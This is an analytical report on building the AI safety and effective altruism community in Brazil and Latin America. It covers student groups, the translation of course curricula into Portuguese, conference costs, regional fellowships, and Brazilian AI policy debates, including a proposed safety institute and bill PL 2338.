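A student group with many members can still depend on two or three organisers, who graduate, get busy or move on to something else. Alignment Ecosystem Development attributes the closure of a group in Uppsala, Sweden, to its founder running out of time. impactRIO was lucky that its leader stayed on for a master's degree. It also had many second-year members, who could take over if they wanted to.

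The lack of supervisors makes it harder to keep such people. The Rio organisers could name dozens of talented students already researching AI models and capabilities, but had trouble persuading them to switch to safety. No professor at the university worked on safety, so a student who switched would have had no adviser. Someone who had finished both alignment courses had nothing further to do in the group except teach them. The organisers therefore planned to start a research group, and regarded the lack of research and practical work as their biggest missed opportunity.

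The Buenos Aires hub suggests that a group can offer research opportunities without a permanent university lab. It has a couple of hundred members, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, and provides a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Its members have published papers, often after hackathons. A strong group can raise money for scholarships more easily, so the scholarships may be as much a result of the hub's success as a cause.

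Jobs are harder to create. Nearly all of them are abroad, so a good group keeps losing the people best able to run it. Some who leave can help from a distance, but they can't book a room or notice that a first-year student has stopped coming.

Funding has become easier to get, at least for groups devoted to AI safety. In July 2025, Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* announced that Open Philanthropy was handing over its funding of AI safety student organisers to Kairos, which would combine it with mentoring. Organisers without a legal entity would get a card with a spending limit instead of a payment into their bank account, which should suit an unofficial club. EA groups had to apply elsewhere, so impactRIO benefited from choosing AI safety early. But Kairos offers personal stipends only to graduate students, so undergraduates who need to earn money still have to run groups unpaid.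 Groups also now rely on one organisation for both money and advice.

A regional network might have helped small groups share speakers and replace organisers. LANAIS, the Latin American Network for AI Safety, launched in June 2025 because its founders thought local efforts were isolated and short of money. By spring 2026, Alignment Ecosystem Development listed it as inactive. Like the local groups, its organisers were presumably short of time.

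### Other groups in 2025

There is no public sign that an AI safety student group was active in 2025 at USP or at Unicamp, the large state university in Campinas. This is surprising because both are among the country's main sources of computer scientists. A small club could easily be missing from international directories, particularly if it organised on WhatsApp in Portuguese.

CEGIA and AI Safety Brazil work outside the student groups. CEGIA has helped the field grow and brought safety into debates about governance, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*. AI Safety Brazil covers both AI safety and AI ethics. In March 2026, Alignment Ecosystem Development rated it "very active", one step above impactRIO's rating, and described monthly meetups, study groups and work with universities and researchers. AI Safety Brazil doesn't belong to a single campus, so it doesn't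 have to close when one class of students graduates. A student in São Paulo or Campinas could also take part without first founding a group.

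## Teaching in Portuguese and reaching a wider public

The Rio students had trouble with the reading partly because it was in English. Luan Marques, a translator involved in EA Brazil, was already translating course material into Portuguese. He and Fernando Moreno, who runs the Brazilian careers website 80.000 Horas, had translated BlueDot's governance curriculum, which the student group in Ribeirão Preto had used. Marques then translated the alignment curriculum, finishing at the beginning of June 2024, when the Rio group was at or near the end of its third course.

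### Two curricula for very little money

In *Support to translate BlueDot Impact’s AI alignment curriculum into (Br) Portuguese*, Marques asked for donations on Manifund and explained how he would do the translation. BlueDot had given him permission, but the readings had many authors, so he wrote to them as well. For 57 of the 64 pieces, an author agreed or the licence already allowed translation. He was still waiting for eight replies, although these figures leave only seven pieces.

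He translated the material with Google, DeepL and, mostly, ChatGPT, then corrected the output by hand. He found the tools impressive but unreliable on idioms, complicated grammar, context and consistent terminology. Consistency matters in a beginners' course because a student who sees one concept under three Portuguese names may think they are three different concepts. The video subtitles needed more manual work because most of the English originals were poorly made. Both curricula are free to read on 80.000 Horas.

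The alignment curriculum was about 176,920 words long. Marques found a standard rate of nine US cents a word for translation into Portuguese, but knew many experienced Brazilian translators who charged six. He assumed that correcting a machine translation should cost about 70% as much as translating from scratch, so he estimated four to six cents a word, or about $7,100 to $10,600 in total.

He raised $3,300, which is under two cents a word and less than half his lowest estimate. Over the two to three months he expected to need, that is $1,100 to $1,650 a month. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, had turned him down and suggested Manifund. He never heard back from the EA Infrastructure Fund.

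Araujo, Condor Camp's cofounder, backed the project from a small budget he had to give away on Manifund. He said that Open Philanthropy had once paid for several translations but now preferred larger operations to part-time individuals, and that Marques was one of the translators left without funding. Araujo had not read Marques's translations and relied on his experience with similar texts. There is no public review of their quality.

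### Who needed a translation?

Marques had asked about this in Rio, where 12 people regularly came to the group's meetings. Four said translated material would improve their understanding by 50%, and another four said 10%. If the remaining four expected no improvement, the average is 20%. These figures are guesses, and it is unclear what a 50% better understanding would mean. But the group was already reading the English texts with the help of free machine translation, so the eight were presumably hoping for better translations than that.

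Araujo expected most of the audience to read English fairly well, although the survey made him less sure of the objection. He also wondered whether the money would have been better spent on a more widely spoken language, such as Spanish. Both men worried that the Portuguese version would go out of date as BlueDot updated its curriculum. Marques added that the Rio answers might not apply to the wider public he hoped to reach online. Most Brazilians read less English than students at an elite university, but those who already know of AI safety may well have heard of it in English.

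The case for translation is much stronger for governance than for alignment. Almost all alignment research is in English, so a student who can't follow the introductory readings in English will not get far in the field. A translation can at most make the first few months easier. But a lawyer or civil servant in Brasília can spend a whole career working on Brazilian technology law in Portuguese. Marques and his colleagues were right to plan an online course on governance first and one on alignment later.

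At this price, the alignment translation didn't need many readers to be worthwhile. If 33 people studied from it, it cost $100 per person, compared with about $2,540 for a place at the South African camp. Neither curriculum has public readership figures. Language models have improved since 2024, so a student can now get a usable Portuguese version of a new article in minutes. Anyone repeating the project would mostly be paying an editor to choose the readings and keep the terms consistent.

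Hardly any courses used the translations. In mid-2024 Marques reported that the online programme hadn't started and that he saw few prospects of using the material the following semester. The group in Ribeirão Preto seemed inactive, and the one in Rio was unsure how to continue. A third group, on USP's main campus in São Paulo, was becoming active again and had expressed interest. No public record shows that this group used the curricula or that the online course ever ran.

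That gap was serious because the course could have reached people outside two or three universities. EA Brazil had some of the necessary experience, since Condor had been running an introductory EA course regularly. But it seems nobody had the time to recruit students and lead the discussions. There was also no budget for teaching, because the donors had paid only for a text.

### Two conferences in São Paulo

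EA Brazil reached far more people with the EA Brazil Summit, the movement's first national conference in the country, held on 29 June 2024 at USP's innovation centre. About 220 people came, and 62% of them were new to EA. According to *Announcing EA Brazil Summit*, the main aim was to expand and strengthen the Brazilian EA community, so the day covered the movement's other causes as well as AI safety.

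Marques named AI safety as one of the main subjects and hoped the event would lead people to form new groups. The organisers counted 13 talks, seven workshops and four question sessions with experts, but did not say how many dealt with AI. Animal welfare was probably at least as prominent, and may have interested some newcomers to EA more than AI did. The Brazilian Vegetarian Society provided the food, and the organisers publicised the event through animal protection organisations as well as universities.

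The attendance figure of 220 is approximate because name tags arrived late and the building's reception let in many people who weren't on the list. It includes 36 speakers and 40 volunteers, so if no one was both, about 144 people came only to attend.

The organisers put the cost at $45 a person, based on a $10,000 budget from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the nonprofit that supports the movement's conferences. Including the donated food, which they valued at $5,500 to $6,300, raises the cost to between $70 and $74. Neither estimate includes the pay of the two main organisers, Leo Arruda and Juana Martinez, who already had funding as EA Brazil's national coordinators. After a reader asked why the salaries were left out, Arruda added a note about them to the published account. The reader then suggested estimating the time the two had spent, but no estimate has been added. Planning had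 started in early April, so the cost of their time was probably considerable.

The São Paulo summit cost less per person per day than Mexico City's EA conference in March 2025, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between the headline figures. *EAGxCDMX 2025 Retrospective* (Ikta, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) reported 182 attendees, and the budget of $120,849 works out at about $664 each. That event lasted three days, and the budget included $36,135 for the organisers and $40,450 in travel support. Without those two items, it cost about $81 per person per day. The São Paulo summit cost $61 to $65 on the same basis, counting the donated food and leaving out travel support.

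Sixty people, or 27% of those present, answered the São Paulo survey. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the summit at just over 9 out of 10 and reported making 6.1 new connections, 46% of which they thought might prove "impactful". The organisers also gave a total of 850 connections, which is only 3.9 per attendee, and did not explain how they got this figure. They published no follow-up on whether anyone joined an AI safety course or started a group.

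The next conference, EAGxSãoPaulo, was larger and more selective. It was planned for 22 to 24 August 2025, and *Announcing EAGx São Paulo* called it the second EA conference in Brazil and the first international one. EAGx conferences are regional events that local volunteers or staff organise with central funding. Effective Altruism's *EAGxSãoPaulo 2025* gives a planned size of 300 people, with 70% of the content in Portuguese and the rest split equally between Spanish and English.

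The conference advertised AI safety and governance as one of five topics, alongside animal welfare, global health, global catastrophic risks, and movement building and philanthropy. The organisers gave priority to applicants who already understood EA and had taken part in it. That makes sense for a conference built around individual meetings, but it put machine learning students with no interest in the wider movement at a disadvantage.

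There is no public record of how many people attended, how many sessions dealt with AI, or what attendees did afterwards. Effective Altruism puts the cost of its conferences at $500 to $2,000 a person, with EAGx events towards the lower end. At $500 each, a conference for 300 people would cost $150,000, about half of Open Philanthropy's first grant to Condor Camp. Some figures should be available by now for a conference on that scale, even if only satisfaction scores.

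### Programmes elsewhere in Latin America

Brazilians who wanted more than a conference could look to programmes elsewhere in Latin America. Carreras con Impacto, an organisation that trains Latin American students to work on catastrophic risks, offered online courses and a mentoring programme. ML4Good ran its coding bootcamp in Colombia. Other organisers set up the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City and proposed a LATAM Research Fellowship.

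| Programme | Format | Open to | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carreras con Impacto | Online courses of 8 and 16 hours, then 14 weeks with a mentor | Students across Latin America | 351 accepted from 1,449 applications; 10 mentored projects |
| AI Futures Fellowship | Eight weeks in Mexico City, January and February 2024 | Students and early-career researchers worldwide | None |
| LATAM Research Fellowship | 12 weeks with a mentor | Latin American students and professionals | Seven mentors sought |
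| ML4Good Colombia | Ten days, 11–21 April 2025 | Latin Americans with coding experience | None |

All four were open to Brazilians, but none has published its participants' nationalities, and there is no public evidence that any of them admitted a Brazilian. Cost and language may have kept some away. The Colombian bootcamp was free, but ML4Good again left most participants to pay for their own travel. At Carreras con Impacto, most students gave their final presentations in Spanish. Brazilians can usually read Spanish without much difficulty, but presenting a research project in it is harder.

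Carreras con Impacto published the most about its courses. It accepted about 24% of applicants to its online courses, and 67% of those accepted, roughly 236 people, finished. The longer course lasted eight weeks and combined theory with case studies and exercises. Students could then propose a project, and the organisation chose ten of 62 proposals for the first mentoring cohort. Participants promised at least ten hours a week and had to produce a report.

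Only three of the ten projects were about AI. One considered what Latin America could learn from European law on biometric data. Another used open-source tools to replicate a method for breaking down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The third examined an American scheme for giving more researchers access to computing power. The other seven covered subjects such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons and communication, so the 1,449 applications can't all be counted as interest in AI safety.

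The programme also asked participants what would have happened without it. Of those participants, 64% said they would not otherwise have learned about catastrophic risks or how to choose between causes, and 73% said they would not have carried out their project. These percentages are consistent with seven and eight people out of 11. The second answer is not very informative, because the participants had designed their projects for this programme and had mentors to help. It would be more useful to know how many of the 52 rejected proposals went ahead anyway.

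Two alumni, Fernando Avalos and Jose Gelvez, later cofounded the AI Safety Initiative Colombia, and Avalos won a place at an ML4Good bootcamp. ML4Good then organised its Colombian bootcamp with a partner called AI Safety Colombia, presumably the same group. Within a short time, an online course had led to a local organisation that could help host technical training. This is only one case, and it may have been mostly due to two energetic people. But a Portuguese course on the same model might have done something similar in Brazil, where Marques's material was ready to use.

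The two fellowships aimed to provide research experience. The AI Futures Fellowship brought people to the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México, a private university, to work on a project with a mentor. It didn't require a technical background and offered each mentor $1,000. It overlapped with the Condor Camp held in the same city that February, so the Brazilian students could easily have met the fellows, though there is no public account of them doing so.

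The LATAM Research Fellowship's organisers wanted to start with five governance mentors and two alignment mentors, each leading a team in weekly one-hour meetings. They hoped to find people without the credentials that better-known programmes look for. They described the fellowship as an early-stage idea and asked for criticism, including examples of similar projects that had failed. There is no public record of a first cohort. The fellowship would have suited the Rio students who had run out of courses to take, if it had found enough mentors.

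### Policy work in 2025 and 2026

Brazilian policy organisations, including CEGIA (Centro de Estudos em Governança de Inteligência Artificial), took up AI safety more openly in these years. CEGIA's director of strategy, Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris, was due to speak about Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, at the online hackathon for the Global South in June 2026. Apart Research's *HackTalk* lists the bill among Urtubey De Césaris's main concerns, along with international coordination, training in governance and technical safety, and the creation of a Brazilian AI safety institute. No public source connects CEGIA's origins with Condor Camp.

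Several governments, beginning with the British in November 2023, had set up institutes to test advanced models and develop safety standards. Brazil had signed the declaration from the British summit that month but had no institute of its own. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio) had published a detailed proposal for one with support from CEBRI, a Brazilian international relations think tank. CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* describes a technical body that would advise the government and companies without regulating them.

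The institute would do research, write practical guidelines and connect Brazilian organisations with one another and with institutes abroad. It would adapt existing tests and standards. Experts from several sectors would govern it, so that neither the government nor companies could take it over. ITS Rio left open whether the institute should be an independent centre or a government body. Officials would find it harder to take part formally in an independent centre, while a government body would have trouble raising money from outside the state.

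The word "opportunities" in the name reflects a disagreement with the community that Condor was trying to build. ITS Rio thought the existing institutes had concentrated too heavily on risk, and reported growing concern that talk of existential threats exaggerated the dangers. It wanted the Brazilian institute to promote the use of AI as well. Microsoft, which sells AI, paid for part of the report. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and many Brazilians with no connection to the company would agree with it.

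ITS Rio discussed a draft at two private meetings, with more than 40 researchers in Paris in February 2025 and the next month with more than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government organisations. Some participants wanted the institute to keep to safety and work on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow. CEBRI's examples include mass surveillance and social scoring, where a government rates its citizens' behaviour. Neither of these serious harms involves a system escaping human control, so an institute built around them could still neglect the risks taught at the camps.

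Participants also worried about duplication. Brazil already has Inmetro, a national standards and measurement agency with its own AI centre, and the national AI plan includes a future centre for algorithmic transparency and reliable AI. Using Inmetro's laboratories and staff might be quicker than founding a new institute. Access to models would still be a problem. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes the region's countries as consumers with little influence over computing power, model access or the rules for releasing systems. An advisory institute could not force a foreign company to hand over a model for testing, though membership of the international network of institutes might help.

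The report has one indirect connection with Condor. ITS Rio based much of its account of the existing institutes on work by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Araujo works. This suggests that a Brazilian working abroad can be close to research that people in Brazil find useful. ITS Rio does not mention the camps, and the connection is not evidence that they led to the proposal.

CEBRI then held a seminar on AI governance in São Paulo in August 2025, the same month as the planned EA conference. The discussions led to CEBRI's *The São Paulo Charter on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a set of guidelines for Brazil and Latin America that calls for responsible, inclusive and innovation-driven governance. There is no public sign that the two events were connected.

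Meanwhile, PL 2338 moved slowly. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version would create a national system for regulating AI, with an authority able to audit companies and punish violations. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote until he reached an agreement with the Senate, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. By July, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), Congress had postponed it until after that year's elections.

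The delay makes the downside of Araujo's advice to teach first and lobby later look smaller than it did in 2023. People who spent the first years running courses still had a chance to argue for a provision on loss of control before the final vote. But they would have to persuade deputies to reopen a text the Senate had already approved, and groups such as CEGIA were better placed to try than a student club.
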